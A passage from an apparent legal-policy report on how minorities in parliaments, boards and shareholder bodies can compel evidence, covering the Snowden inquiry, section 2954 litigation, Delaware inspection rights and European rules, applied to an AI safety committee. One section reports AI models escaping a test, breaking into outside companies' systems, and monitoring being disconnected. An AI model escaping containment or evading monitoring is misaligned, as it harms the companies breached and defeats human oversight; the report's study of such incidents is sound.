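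The Court's reasoning is weakest on the special investigator. It held that the investigator's report could not replace the lists, but then counted the report as a reason why the committee could do without them. The two opposition parties rejected the arrangement entirely. In their dissent attached to the committee's final report, *Sondervotum der Fraktionen DIE LINKE. und BÜNDNIS 90/DIE GRÜNEN* (2017), they said that the investigator had examined the lists together with the BND and that the government had only pretended to allow an investigation. Peters (2015) had asked at the time, in *Der Sonderermittler zum NSA-Untersuchungsausschuss*, whether the arrangement was a sham.

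The compromise had some merit, because a trusted reader can protect a real secret and still check part of what officials claim. The expert's report confirmed that the NSA's search terms had targeted embassies and European governments. But the members could not look for anything the expert had overlooked or judge which targets mattered. The committee's majority had also accepted this substitute before the Court ruled, so the minority was arguing against both the government and its own committee.

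### A witness whom everyone had agreed to hear

The same committee voted unanimously on 8 May 2014 to hear Snowden as a witness. He was living in Russia, and the members could not agree on where he should testify. The government warned that bringing him to Germany would damage relations with the United States, which wanted him arrested. The majority proposed an informal conversation in Moscow and then a video link. Snowden was willing to testify in principle but turned down both.

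The opposition took the matter to the Constitutional Court, which dismissed its application in December 2014. The Court held that the time and place of a hearing are part of how a committee carries out an order for evidence, which the majority controls. The government had only given provisional opinions in its letters and had not yet refused anything.

In October 2015 the opposition tried again with a different motion, which called on the committee to ask the government to let Snowden enter Germany for a hearing, protect him from extradition, and say when it could do so. The majority instead asked the government whether its opinion had changed, which it had not. A further attempt at a video hearing failed. In August 2016 the two opposition members applied to the investigating judge at the Bundesgerichtshof.

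The judge ruled in the minority's favour on 11 November 2016, in *BGH 1 BGs 125/16 (1 ARs 1/16)*. A minority can normally decide only whether the committee takes evidence, not how. But Snowden would testify only in Germany, so refusing to arrange a hearing there amounted to refusing the evidence. The judge also held that section 17 covers carrying out an order to take evidence as well as passing it. Otherwise a majority could approve the minority's motions and never carry them out.

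The committee's lawyers argued that Snowden was unavailable as a witness because Germany might have to extradite him. The judge replied that this was not yet known, since the government had never made a binding decision and the request was meant to obtain one. The committee did not have to decide first whether the government could lawfully agree. At most, it could refuse to make a request that was obviously illegal.

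She also took a more generous view of small minorities than the Constitutional Court had a month earlier. In her reading, the Act gives the right to any quarter of a committee, even if that quarter represents less than a quarter of the Bundestag. Because the right is only statutory, such a minority cannot take it to the Constitutional Court, which is why parliament had allowed applications to the investigating judge. She ordered the committee to vote again and, if a quarter still supported the motion, to approve it.

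The majority appealed, and on 1 December the committee postponed the new vote until the appeal was over. Two weeks later, in *BGH 3 ARs 20/16* (2016), a panel of the same court suspended the judge's order. The panel pointed out that an appeal does not automatically suspend an order, so a losing party cannot decide for itself whether to obey. But it considered the outcome of the appeal open, and feared that an immediate vote would in effect settle the case before the judges had decided it. It took into account that the parliamentary term was running out, and noted that the opposition had waited about 20 months after losing at the Constitutional Court before applying to the investigating judge.

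The last order in the court's case history, *NSA-Untersuchungsausschuss*, dates from 23 February 2017. Snowden never testified. In their dissent that June, Die Linke and the Greens (Bündnis 90/Die Grünen) blamed the government and the committee's majority for this, and regretted that court decisions had supported them. By then, more than three years had passed since the unanimous vote to hear him. The delay did the majority little harm, because the inquiry had to end with the parliamentary term whether or not he had appeared.

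The opposition nevertheless called the inquiry important and very successful. It credited the committee with showing that the BND had tapped data in Frankfurt between 2005 and 2008 without a legal basis, in a joint operation with the NSA. It also complained that the government had blacked out or removed large parts of the files, given the committee masses of badly organised paper and moved reading rooms outside parliament. It said the majority had often accepted the government's secrecy classifications. Both opposition parties had reasons to praise their own work and blame the coalition. But few of the methods they describe involved a formal vote against a motion for evidence, the kind of decision that section 17 most directly lets a quarter of the committee challenge.

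## The United States Congress and other parliaments

A quarter of the members of a German committee of inquiry can force the majority to order evidence, but a minority in the US Congress usually has no such power. Congress investigates mainly through its committees, whose strongest tool is the subpoena, a legal order to testify or hand over documents. In *Maloney v. Murphy*, the federal appeals judge Millett (2020) explained that a House committee can vote to issue a subpoena or let its chair issue one, and that the majority party chooses the chairs. Minority members can ask for a subpoena, but they need the chair or part of the majority to agree.

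Chairs also control who takes part in an interview. In December 2026, congressional investigators questioned Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia. According to *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda* (Hendrix and Jackson, 2026), Jim Himes, a Democrat on the House intelligence committee, complained that its Republican chair had kept the committee out of the interviews. Himes could only promise that the committee would pursue the matter the following year, when his party would be in charge.

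### The exception of 1928

Congress has made one notable exception. Under the U.S. Code's *Information to committees of Congress on request* (2011), better known as section 2954 of title 5, a federal agency "shall submit" information requested by seven members of the House committee or five members of the Senate committee that oversees the workings of government, provided that it relates to a matter within the committee's jurisdiction. The members send the request directly to the agency without needing the chair to schedule it or the committee to vote on it, so the majority has no opportunity to delay or narrow it.

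The law dates from 1928, when Congress was repealing 128 statutes that had required agencies to send it regular reports. According to the House and Senate reports on the bill, members would learn more by asking for what they wanted to know. Millett saw the threshold as protection against harassment, because a member with a private obsession must persuade six colleagues to sign.

That protection has weakened. In 1928 the House committee had 21 members, eight of them from the minority party, so seven signatures represented a third of the committee and nearly the whole minority. By 2017 the committee had 42 members, and seven was a sixth of them. A rule that requires a fixed number of signatures, rather than a share of the members, becomes easier to use when the body grows and harder when it shrinks.

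The law also sets no deadline and no procedure for handling a refusal. It does not name a court or anyone else to settle disputes, so what happens after the demand depends largely on the agency.

### The hotel lease

The most important test of the law concerned the lease of a Washington hotel. In 2013 the General Services Administration (GSA), which manages federal property, leased the Old Post Office building to a company owned by Donald Trump and his children. The lease barred elected federal officials from benefiting from it. After Trump won the 2016 election, Elijah Cummings, the senior Democrat on the House oversight committee, and ten colleagues requested records under section 2954. GSA gave them lease amendments, a budget estimate and monthly income statements, and said that doing so was consistent with the law.

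After Trump took office in January 2017, Cummings asked for more, including the hotel's latest monthly reports and GSA's correspondence with Trump's company. GSA told him to make the request under section 2954. He and seven other members did so on 8 February, but GSA did not answer until July. In a one-page letter that did not mention section 2954, it said that individual members had no authority to conduct oversight unless the House or a committee delegated it to them. The law was the same as a few months earlier, but GSA now answered to the president whose lease it was supervising.

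Seventeen Democrats on the committee sued in November 2017, represented by lawyers from the advocacy group Public Citizen, which describes the case in *Cummings v. Horne / Maloney v. Carnahan*. A district judge dismissed the case in August 2018 because the members lacked standing, which requires anyone who sues in federal court to have suffered a concrete and personal injury. The judge thought the right to the information belonged to Congress as a whole, so its loss was not personal to the members who had asked for it.

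In December 2020 the Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit reversed that decision by two votes to one. Millett compared the members to people who request records under the Freedom of Information Act. Anyone can make such a request and sue if an agency refuses it, and GSA conceded that these members could do so too. GSA's refusal in this case also affected only the members who had asked, because the other 34 members of the committee had requested nothing.

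Judge Ginsburg, who dissented, thought the members should seek a subpoena instead. Millett replied that this would make the law pointless, since a majority can already issue subpoenas. She also did not believe that Congress in 1928 had expected minorities to wait until they won an election. One party had controlled the House for 32 of the 38 years between 1895 and 1933.

In Ginsburg's view, the power to investigate belongs to the House, and section 2954 only gives members a tool for the committee's work. When an agency refuses to cooperate, the House suffers the injury, and only the House can authorise a lawsuit. He predicted "ruinous" consequences if courts enforced such requests, because a minority party, or even a fringe of it, could harass senior officials against the wishes of everyone else in the House. He accepted that obtaining a subpoena and then a vote of the House was more cumbersome,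 but considered those steps a necessary check on demands made for personal or eccentric reasons.

In *Maloney v. Carnahan* (2022), the full D.C. Circuit refused the losing side's request to reconsider the ruling, over the objections of four judges. Judge Rao, writing for the four, warned that the same reasoning would allow even a single member of Congress to sue the executive. Judge Millett answered that members had invoked the law only a handful of times in three decades and that no flood of lawsuits had followed. The lack of lawsuits is weaker evidence than it looks, because members had little reason to sue while judges were denying them standing. Mank (2022), in *Do Seven Members of Congress have Article III Standing to Sue*, counts two district court decisions that had denied standing before the appeals court ruled, including the one it reversed.

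### Documents without a precedent

The members got most of their documents before the courts settled the law. After the lawsuit began, GSA released only a limited set of records that anyone could have requested. When Joe Biden became president in 2021, the Democrats, who by then controlled the House, asked again. This time GSA handed over nonpublic documents, according to the law firm Arnold & Porter's *Senate Democrats Invoke Rare Rule to Demand Epstein Files From DOJ* (2025). Biden's Justice Department still asked the Supreme Court to overturn the ruling that had favoured the members, so administrations of both parties opposed letting members sue.

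The Supreme Court agreed to hear the case in May 2023. The members then dropped it, since they had nearly everything they had asked for. On 26 June the Court vacated (cancelled) the appeals court's judgment, leaving no binding precedent. The docket in SCOTUSblog's *Carnahan v. Maloney* records that Justice Jackson disagreed and would have dismissed the Supreme Court case without vacating the judgment.

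It is therefore uncertain whether seven members can take an agency to court. Even the cancelled ruling decided only that the members had standing. It left open whether section 2954 gives them a right to sue, and whether Congress can constitutionally give a few of its members an enforceable claim against the executive. Mank adds that a 2021 Supreme Court decision may require members to prove that the missing information harmed them. The case ended more than six years after Cummings's request of February 2017, and the nonpublic records were finally released because of a change of government.

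Senate Democrats tried the law again on 29 July 2025. Eight members of the Senate oversight committee, three more than they needed, asked the Justice Department for all its material on the case against Jeffrey Epstein, the financier charged with sex trafficking. The law firm Arnold & Porter expected the department to refuse and thought the outcome of any lawsuit was unclear. A majority eventually forced the department to open its files. A few House Republicans joined the Democrats to bring a bill to a vote, and in November Congress passed the Epstein Files Transparency Act, which ordered the department to publish them.

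### Letters to OpenAI

Section 2954 covers only federal agencies, so it gives members no claim on a company's records. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a test and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Because Republicans controlled both chambers of Congress, Democrats who wanted the logs could not issue a subpoena and wrote letters instead.

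On 10 August Casar (2026), a House Democrat from Texas, and 28 colleagues asked OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, to publish the logs and answer 23 numbered questions within two weeks. One signer, Stephen Lynch, had been a plaintiff in the hotel case. The lawmakers requested the models' prompt and written reasoning, and asked how the test had rewarded the models, whether OpenAI had monitored them during the incident, who had classified their level of risk, and how often the company's models had reached the internet without permission. Twenty-two lawmakers sent a similar letter to Anthropic, whose models had broken into three companies' systems, according to Reuters' *US House Democrats seek answers from OpenAI, Anthropic over rogue AI agents*.

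OpenAI replied on 31 August, a week after the deadline. Two days later Casar (2026) wrote back that the reply was insufficient. By his account, OpenAI had referred him to a conference talk, a blog post, technical reports and outside researchers' findings, but had not released the logs. The researchers' reports described the prompt and the scoring incentives without reproducing them. Casar listed nine matters he considered unresolved, including the number of unauthorised connections to the internet and reports that monitoring systems had been disconnected in earlier tests.

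Casar is a critic of the company. Confidential access would have been easier to justify than publication because the logs could help other attackers, but that concern does not apply to a count of incidents or the date of a risk classification.

The lawmakers had also asked in August whether anyone had warned OpenAI of the danger. In October they complained that the reply had not mentioned warnings from two employees, who had told executives months before the break-in that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models in tests. Constantin (2026), in *Twenty House Democrats press OpenAI over fired safety researchers*, reports that their letter cited *The New York Times* for the executives' response that the tests had to move fast so the models could ship on time. Someone who receives an incomplete answer to a letter may never learn what is missing unless an employee or a journalist reveals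 it.

The October letter, which Casar and 19 other Democrats signed, contained 11 more sets of questions, with a deadline of 13 November. The members asked why OpenAI had fired three safety researchers and whether it had fired anyone else for raising concerns. OpenAI said that the three had broken its rules on sensitive information, but the researchers denied sharing confidential information with outsiders. With subpoena power, the members could have questioned both sides under oath.

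In the Senate, the Democrat Blumenthal (2026) wrote to Altman on 9 September to ask whether OpenAI had restricted the evidence it gave to METR and Redwood Research, the two research organisations that had examined the incident, and whether they had received the prompt logs for the whole period. He also asked when OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee had learned of the breaches, what part it had played in the investigation and whether anyone had rejected its recommendations. The answers could show whether the company's own oversight body had been able to do its job, but Blumenthal could not compel OpenAI to give them.

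Members of the majority also write letters. Josh Hawley, a Republican who chaired a Senate subcommittee, sent OpenAI six pages of questions on the same day, with a deadline of 1 October, according to MeriTalk's *Hawley Opens OpenAI Probe Over Hugging Face Security Incident*. But a company has more reason to answer the majority, which can follow a letter with a subpoena. OpenAI publicly responded to Hawley that it had investigated extensively and published a detailed report, according to Boston 25 News' *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach of AI startup*.

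That response also answered Chris Van Hollen, a Democratic senator who wanted OpenAI to give federal cybersecurity agencies the information they would need to assess its models. His proposal could have given the minority an indirect route to the evidence. Once an agency holds a company's records, seven House members or five senators could try to get them under section 2954. But the agency might deny the request to protect the company's secrets, and it would again be unclear whether the members could sue.

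### What the 2026 elections change

The Democrats will be able to issue subpoenas themselves once they take control of Congress on 3 January 2027. The elections of November 2026 gave them 56 of the 100 seats in the Senate and at least 258 of the 435 in the House, according to WSOC-TV's *Democrats clinch a historic House majority of at least 258 seats*. National Law Review's *Blue Wave, New AI Rules?* reports that Democratic committee leaders in the House have already asked five AI companies to report safety incidents to Congress within 48 hours of detecting them. Trump can veto a bill on AI safety, but a committee does not need his signature to issue a subpoena, so demands for evidence may get further than new laws.

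The elections do not give minorities any new rights. Casar will still need the support of a chair or a committee majority. The Republicans will be the minority in both chambers and can use section 2954, but they have little reason to use it against agencies run by a president of their own party. If they want an AI company's records and the Democrats do not, they too will have to request them by letter, without the power to compel them.

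In most oversight bodies, a minority also cannot gain control by winning an election. Two outvoted members of a company's safety committee cannot campaign for a third seat, and the release they are worried about may be only days away. Even in Congress, evidence can disappear while a minority waits. Robert Garcia, who is due to chair the House oversight committee, has already sent 12 notices asking for documents on other matters to be preserved, according to Outlook India's *A Third Impeachment?*. A safety committee could adopt a similar safeguard by requiring the company to keep the logs, at even one member's demand, while the committee argues about access.

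### Minority inquiries in other parliaments

Several parliaments let a minority start a full inquiry, but they differ in how much the majority can interfere. Austria's system is close to the German one. Since 2015, a quarter of the members of the National Council, the lower house, have been able to force it to set up a committee of inquiry (46 of 183 members). The Constitutional Court settles disputes over evidence, including those in which a quarter of the committee wants evidence that the majority refuses to seek.

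In France, each opposition group in the National Assembly can obtain one committee of inquiry per ordinary session, so a small party does not need allies to reach a threshold. Under such a rule, the German Greens and Die Linke could each have had an inquiry after the 2025 election, although together they fell nine members short of a quarter of the Bundestag. The limit also discourages frivolous requests, because a group that wastes its inquiry has to wait for the next session. A safety committee could likewise allow each member one or two demands a year, which would limit the burden that a persistent objector could impose. But a member who had used up the allowance could not demand evidence about a more serious problem that appeared later that year.

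In the European Parliament, a quarter of the members can request a committee of inquiry, but the full chamber decides whether to create it. The treaty provides only that Parliament "may" do so. The minority can force its opponents to vote openly against an inquiry, which may embarrass them, but it cannot obtain one without some of their votes. Under a similar rule, the two members who want the test logs could force a recorded vote but would lose it three to two.

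Brazil's constitution lets one third of the members of either chamber demand an inquiry. Early in 2021, more than a third of senators signed a request to investigate the government's handling of the Covid pandemic, but the president of the Senate did not open the inquiry. Some of the senators went to the Supreme Court. On 8 April Justice Luís Roberto Barroso ordered the Senate to proceed, because the request met the constitution's conditions and the Senate's president had no discretion to refuse it. The full court upheld his order six days later, and the committee began work before the end of the month.

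## Company law: what one director or a few shareholders can demand

A company director can often demand evidence alone, whereas members of a parliament usually need allies. Company law treats access to the company's records as part of a director's job because directors share responsibility for how the company runs.

Delaware's law governs many of the largest American companies. Under section 220(d) of its General Corporation Law, in the current text published by Counsel Stack, any director may examine the company's books and "other corporate records" for a purpose reasonably related to their work as a director. This right plainly covers a director who wants to read a model's test logs before voting on its release, but not one who wants them for a rival company.

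If the company refuses, the director can apply to the Court of Chancery, a specialist business court that sits without a jury. The director only has to show that they are a director, asked for the records and were refused, according to the law firm Duane Morris's account of *Schnatter v. Papa John's* (2019). The company must then prove that the director's purpose is improper. Management could not do this by arguing that its two-page summary was good enough, because the quality of the summary has no bearing on why the director wants the logs.

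The court can attach any limits or conditions it thinks proper. It could let a director read logs only at the company's offices, or have the company remove working attack code from the copies. According to LexBlog, the court in *Schnatter* said that a director should not have to sign a confidentiality agreement, because directors already owe the company a fiduciary duty, a legal duty of loyalty and care that includes keeping its documents confidential. John Schnatter was suing Papa John's as a shareholder at the time, but the court did not accept that as a reason to reject his request as a director.

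### Nonprofits, subsidiaries and contractors

A nonprofit's directors have the same right. Delaware Code's *Application of chapter to nonstock corporations* (2024) extends the corporation law to companies without shares and does not list section 220 among the exceptions. It treats references to "directors" as references to the members of the governing body.

A parent company director's right to see a subsidiary's files is less clear. This matters at OpenAI, where a nonprofit controls the company that builds the models. Section 220(d) covers "the corporation's" records and does not mention subsidiaries. The director can ask for any test report that the subsidiary has sent to the parent. For logs on the subsidiary's own servers, the director could argue that the parent controls the subsidiary and can get the files by asking. The company could answer that the legislature included subsidiaries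 in the part of section 220 about shareholders, so it must have left them out of the part about directors on purpose.

Under Delaware's statute, a shareholder can get a subsidiary's records only if the parent company already has them or could obtain them through its control of the subsidiary. Owning part of the subsidiary is not enough. In *Weinstein Enterprises v. Orloff*, a lower court had ordered Weinstein to produce the records of Mays, a company in which it held a 45% stake. A committee of the Mays board decided that handing them over was not in Mays's interest. The Delaware Supreme Court reversed the order.

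Records can also end up with a contractor. In its summary of a 2013 case about a Florida investment fund, the law firm Morris James warns that an agent outside Delaware has no statutory duty to produce a company's records and may be beyond the court's reach. The same problem would arise if an AI company's outside evaluator kept the logs, unless the contract required the evaluator to return them.

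### How a board majority can limit access

The best-known ruling on a shut-out director is *Kalisman v. Friedman* (2013). Jason Kalisman sat on the board of Morgans Hotel Group and on a special committee studying the company's strategic options. He was also a founding member of OTK Associates, the company's largest shareholder. In mid-March 2013, OTK announced that it would seek control of the board at the annual meeting planned for 15 May. According to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Delaware Court of Chancery Guidance for Dealing with Dissident Directors* (2013), Kalisman claimed that the committee then kept him uninformed.

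On 29 March the committee's lawyers emailed him to say it would meet the next day to consider a recapitalisation, a restructuring of the company's finances. Another opinion in the dispute, available on the Delaware Courts website, lists the papers for the deal. They included an 84-page purchase agreement and an 83-page letter from Deutsche Bank, too much for anyone to study properly overnight.

Kalisman sued, and on 17 April Vice Chancellor Travis Laster ruled for him. According to JD Supra, the judge ordered the lawyers for the company and the committee to hand over their communications with the other directors, as well as messages within the law firms.

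A company can normally keep its lawyers' advice secret from outsiders, a protection called attorney-client privilege. But Laster held that directors are joint clients of the company's lawyers, since they are all responsible for managing the company. The company therefore cannot use the privilege against one of them. Bouchard (2018) quoted Laster's rule in *In re CBS Corporation Litigation*: "A company cannot pick and choose which directors will receive which information."

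Laster recognised three exceptions. First, those involved may have agreed beforehand to limit a director's access. Second, the board may openly appoint a special committee without the director, and that committee can withhold its own lawyers' advice for as long as its work requires. Third, the board may withhold advice once the director's interests are so opposed to the company's that he can no longer reasonably believe its lawyers are acting for him. The company has to prove when that point came. *Lessons Learned from the CBS-NAI Dispute, Part VI* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2018) points out that the opposition must be openly visible to the director, so the company cannot rely on a conflict that only its lawyers had noticed.

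The CBS case tested the last two exceptions. National Amusements, which Shari Redstone controlled, had about 80% of the votes in the broadcaster CBS but only about 10% of its economic value. It wanted CBS to merge with Viacom, which it also controlled. Three of the 14 CBS directors, including Redstone, were affiliated with National Amusements. In 2016 and again in 2018, the board formed a special committee of independent directors to consider the merger and told the company's staff and advisers to cooperate with the committee. After the two sides went to court in May 2018, National Amusements asked to see what the company's lawyers had written.

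Chancellor Bouchard denied the three directors access to any work the lawyers had done to help the special committees, including work by CBS's regular law firm. The merger proposal had put National Amusements on the other side of the negotiations, and the three directors knew that the committees existed to keep them out. But he let them see the lawyers' other communications with CBS's officers and directors since September 2016, because they had no notice that the lawyers had stopped acting for them on other matters. He put off deciding on communications from the eleven years before that until the parties had specific documents to argue about.

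He also refused to stop the three directors from sharing what they received with National Amusements, because Redstone made the decisions there and he thought it unrealistic to expect her to keep the two roles apart. A similar ruling could worry an AI company if one of its directors represents an investor that also backs a competitor.

### A special committee against a dissenter

Suppose the five-member committee in the running example is a company's whole board. Three directors could use these rulings to shut out the two who want the logs. With those two present, the three vote to form a three-member special committee with all the board's powers over the new model's release, and they direct the engineers to cooperate with it. The special committee then hires a law firm, which interviews the engineers about a worrying test and writes a report. The two dissenters no longer have a vote on the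 release, and the company can claim the report is privileged.

The two directors would still have two arguments. First, the exceptions cover legal advice, and a test log does not become legal advice when someone sends it to a lawyer. The directors could therefore demand the log under section 220(d), though perhaps not the report that explains it. Second, they could argue that they have no interest opposed to the company's. OTK wanted control of the Morgans board and National Amusements wanted a merger, whereas a director who doubts a safety test only disagrees with colleagues.

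The second argument is less certain. An earlier ruling, which both Laster and Bouchard relied on, justified special committees by a director's conflict of interest. But Laster described that exception without mentioning a conflict, saying only that the board must act openly. The three could also claim a conflict if one of the dissenters had threatened to go to a regulator.

In a 2020 ruling about WeWork's parent company, Bouchard held that management, acting without the board, has no authority to cut a director off from the company's privileged information.

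### Evading an order

Winning in court does not guarantee getting the documents. Zurn (2023), in *Bruckel v. TAUC Holdings, LLC*, describes how a company resisted handing them over for two years. Matthew Bruckel, a founder of TAUC, was one of the managers on its board. TAUC was a limited liability company, which comes under a different Delaware statute, but the judge likewise found that Bruckel had a right to unfettered access to records reasonably related to his position.

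Bruckel had made his demand in June 2021, and the judge ruled largely for him after a trial that December. The other managers then stopped meeting as a full board. They held weekly updates in smaller groups, leaving a different person out each time so that the updates would not look like board meetings that excluded him. They met this way more than sixty times in about six months. On 26 February 2023 they received papers on a proposed joint venture, but Bruckel got his on 9 March, the day before the vote. When he said he did not know enough to vote, they approved the deal without answering his questions. The company later proposed to send him board papers through its lawyers, fourteen business days after everyone else received them.

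In April 2023 Zurn found the company in contempt and appointed a receiver, an outside lawyer who would produce the documents in its place. Two months later the receiver reported that the company still had substantial work to do. He also could not reconstruct the company lawyers' search, because they had kept no notes of what they asked for or where people looked. Zurn ordered the company to pay Bruckel's legal fees under a narrow exception to the usual American rule that each side pays its own.

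Zurn thought the best guide to what Bruckel should see was what the other managers were receiving, along with documents showing how they did their work. That test would have worked well for Bruckel if the company had obeyed it. It would help less in the running example, where none of the five members has seen the logs and equal access would give a member only the two-page summary. A director who wants more has to rely on the broader wording of section 220(d), which covers corporate records whether or not any other director has read them.

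A majority of shareholders may be able to end a director's demand for records more simply, by removing the director. Morris James notes a 2012 Delaware decision that a director who leaves the board loses the right to inspect its records. A director of Golden Pacific Bancorp, a California bank holding company, also lost that right, in a case reproduced by FindHOALaw. While his appeal was pending, another company bought the bank and he lost his seat. The judges still considered the legal question because of its public importance.

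### Other ways to write a director's right

California gives the directors of most nonprofits a stronger right on paper. Under California Corporations Code's *§ 6334* (2026), every director has an "absolute right" to inspect and copy all the corporation's records at any reasonable time. Nonprofit Law Blog's *California*, which quotes the full wording, shows that the right also covers the corporation's physical property, so a director could visit the room where staff run a test. The director does not need to give a purpose. California's rule for religious corporations does include a purpose test, which suggests that the legislature left it out here deliberately. If the nonprofit refuses, a court can enforce the demand.

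Like Delaware's rule, section 6334 does not mention subsidiaries. California's rule for business corporations, quoted in *Give the Corporate Director a Serpent Deflector* (Birnberg, 2023), does mention them. The director of a California nonprofit that owns an AI company could therefore have an absolute right to the nonprofit's files but no clear right to the company's test logs. Birnberg adds that even the "absolute" right in the business rule has exceptions.

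Litigation is expensive for one person, and the District of Columbia's rule for nonprofit directors partly addresses this. Under *Inspection of records by directors* in the District's Code, the court can order an inspection at the corporation's expense unless the corporation proves that the director has no right to it. The director must have a purpose related to the job, which can include committee work.

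German law gives a single member of a company's supervisory board the right to demand a report from management, but not the right to see the files. Under section 90(3) of the Stock Corporation Act (AktG), any member can require the management board to report to the whole supervisory board on the company's affairs. Until 2002, if the managers refused, the member needed a colleague's support to insist, but Parliament then removed that condition.

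Section 111(2) gives the power to inspect the books to the supervisory board as a whole. The board can assign the task to a member or hire an expert, but either step takes a majority vote. In the running example, one member could make management explain the hacking test to all five members but could not open the log. Management would write the explanation, so it might be little more than a longer summary.

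Sending the report to everyone prevents a member from collecting information for private use and ensures that the three who did not want the information receive it too. After the payments company Wirecard collapsed in 2020, Germany also let each member of an audit committee question the heads of the relevant departments. The questions go through the committee's chair, and the management board must be told about them. The chair must share the answers with the other members. A committee could learn far more from an engineer who runs safety tests than from the chief executive's summary, though having the chair handle every question can cause delays.

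Italian law lets one person look at a company's records directly. Most large Italian companies have a separate board of statutory auditors, called *sindaci*, who check that the directors obey the law and manage the company properly. Article 2403-bis of the Civil Code allows each auditor to carry out inspections alone at any time. In listed companies, the 1998 Consolidated Law on Finance reserves at least one seat for an auditor elected by minority shareholders, and the chair must be an auditor the minority elected. The person who sets the agenda therefore does not owe the position to the majority, which an individual right to inspect would not ensure. The statutory auditors only supervise, while the directors still make the company's decisions.

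### Shareholders who want an investigation

Shareholders are further from the company's daily work than directors and generally do not owe it the same duties, so they must meet stricter conditions to demand information. Germany and the Netherlands let a minority of shareholders ask a court for an independent investigation, while Delaware lets a single shareholder ask for documents.

| Procedure | Who can apply | What they must show | Who pays |
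|---|---|---|---|
| German special audit (AktG 142) | Holders of 1% of the share capital, or of shares with a nominal value of €100,000 | Facts that justify suspecting dishonesty or a gross breach of the law or the company's articles | The company, unless the applicants misled the court deliberately or through gross negligence |
| Dutch inquiry procedure | Generally holders of 10% of the capital in smaller companies and 1% in the largest, or €20 million of shares in a listed company | Well-founded reasons to doubt the company's policy or the way it is run | The company, up to a limit set by the court; it may recover the money from applicants who had no reasonable grounds |
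| Delaware inspection (section 220(b)) | Any shareholder | Good faith, a proper purpose and records specifically related to it | Normally each side pays its own lawyers |

German shareholders must first ask the general meeting to appoint a special auditor. If the majority votes no, the minority can ask a court to appoint one, who can examine the company's books and question its managers. The €100,000 threshold is based on the shares' nominal value, which is often far below the market price. If shares with a nominal value of €1 trade at €50, the applicants need a stake worth €5 million. In a very large company, that is much less than 1%. The requirement to show suspicious facts is therefore the bigger obstacle, especially for shareholders who want the investigation because they do not yet have the facts.

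The Dutch test is easier to meet because doubts about how the company is run can be enough, even without suspicion of dishonesty. Applicants must first send the company their objections in writing and give it time to respond. The case then goes to the Enterprise Chamber, a specialist division of the Amsterdam Court of Appeal, which decides whether to appoint investigators with access to the company's records. The Chamber can also impose temporary measures while the case continues, such as suspending a director. Trade unions can also apply, as can the public prosecutor on public interest grounds.

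Both countries make the company pay for an investigation obtained by a minority, so the cost falls on all shareholders, including the majority that voted against it. If the minority had to pay, only those who could afford an investigation could use the right. The rules on misleading or unreasonable applications give the minority a reason to be careful.

### Delaware's narrower list

Delaware does not set a minimum shareholding, but it has narrowed the records a shareholder can inspect. The Delaware General Assembly's *An Act To Amend Title 8 Of The Delaware Code*, which the governor signed on 25 March 2025, replaced the undefined phrase "books and records" with a list of nine kinds of document. These include the charter, three years of financial statements, minutes of board and committee meetings, and materials given to the board or a committee in connection with its actions.

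A shareholder who wants any other records must normally show a compelling need and prove by "clear and convincing evidence" that those specific records are necessary. Zeberkiewicz and Mammarella (2025), one of whom helped draft the amendments, explain that this higher standard applies to emails and text messages. The shareholder must also show a proper purpose, whereas when a director asks for records, the company must show that the director's purpose is improper.

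In the running example, the list would probably give a shareholder the two-page summary, because the committee received it before voting on the release, but not the logs. If the two members obtain the logs and put them before the committee for its decision, shareholders may be able to ask for them too. The company's lawyers may therefore prefer that the committee see as little as possible, even though the company can redact what is unrelated to the shareholder's purpose and restrict how the shareholder uses the rest.

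The legislature chose not to apply the new list to directors. It added "other corporate records" to section 220(d), so a director can ask for documents not on the list. For someone who wants evidence, a board seat is therefore much more useful than even a large shareholding.

### Applying these rules to a safety committee

Whether a member of a safety committee has any of these rights depends first on whether that person is a director. Board members who sit on the committee keep their rights as directors. An outside expert on an advisory panel has no right under section 220(d), however important the panel is, and would need one by contract. A contract can grant broader rights than the statute. TAUC's operating agreement let Bruckel's representative inspect the records of the companies TAUC operated as well as TAUC's own. Zurn also noted that the contractual right, unlike the statutory one,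 did not depend on a proper purpose.

The same contract would have to create a duty of confidentiality, because courts trust directors with secrets partly because of their fiduciary duty. The fiduciary duty is an imperfect fit for safety work because a director owes it to the company, and a member who asks for logs to protect the public may be asking for information the company would rather not have. The interests of the company and the public usually coincide, since a dangerous release can bring lawsuits and ruin the company's reputation. Where they might not, a charter that makes safety part of the member's job would make it harder for the company to call the purpose of the request improper.

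A court is harder to replace. Without the Court of Chancery, Kalisman would have had to rely on his colleagues' goodwill, and even with it, the ruling came about a month after OTK's announcement. Bruckel waited much longer. Edward McGowan, a director who owned almost 19% of Empress Entertainment, sued after the company broke its promises to produce records, according to an opinion from the Delaware Courts. He obtained everything in a settlement, but had to return to the judge over his legal fees. If a model is due for release in ten days, a director who wins access after a month gets the evidence too late to affect the release. A safety committee would need a referee who can decide within days, or a rule that delays the release until the decision.

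Even a fast referee could order only what the right covers. Under Section 220(d), a director could get the existing log of the invented hacking test but could not make the company repeat the test with the monitor on or with more steps. German and Dutch investigators can question people and write a new report, but shareholders can call on them only through a court, and they mainly establish what has already happened. A German supervisory board can hire an expert to examine the company's records, but only if most of its members agree.

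## Studies of how often such powers are used and what follows

Laws and court rulings show what a minority may demand, but not how often minorities use these powers or what follows. Parliaments have the longest records. A few researchers have also counted what company directors do in meetings. None of the counts and studies below covers an AI company's oversight body, so they can only suggest how a right to evidence might work there.

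### Inquiries and questions in the Bundestag

The Bundestag set up 27 committees of inquiry between 1949 and 1990, according to its *Statistische Gesamtübersicht* (2025). The number per term ranged from none in 1957–1961 to nine in 1949–1953, but these figures do not show who asked for the inquiries. The Bundestag's *Oppositionelles Verhalten* (2022) gives the opposition's share for the eight terms from 1990 to 2021. It also counts minor interpellations, sets of written questions that an opposition party can send to the government without allies.

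| Term | Committees of inquiry | Demanded by the opposition | Minor interpellations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1990–1994 | 3 | 1 | 1,382 |
| 1994–1998 | 2 | 1 | 2,070 |
| 1998–2002 | 1 | 1 | 1,813 |
| 2002–2005 | 2 | 2 | 797 |
| 2005–2009 | 2 | 2 | 3,299 |
| 2009–2013 | 2 | 1 | 3,629 |
| 2013–2017 | 5 | 3 | 3,953 |
| 2017–2021 | 3 | 2 | 11,677 |

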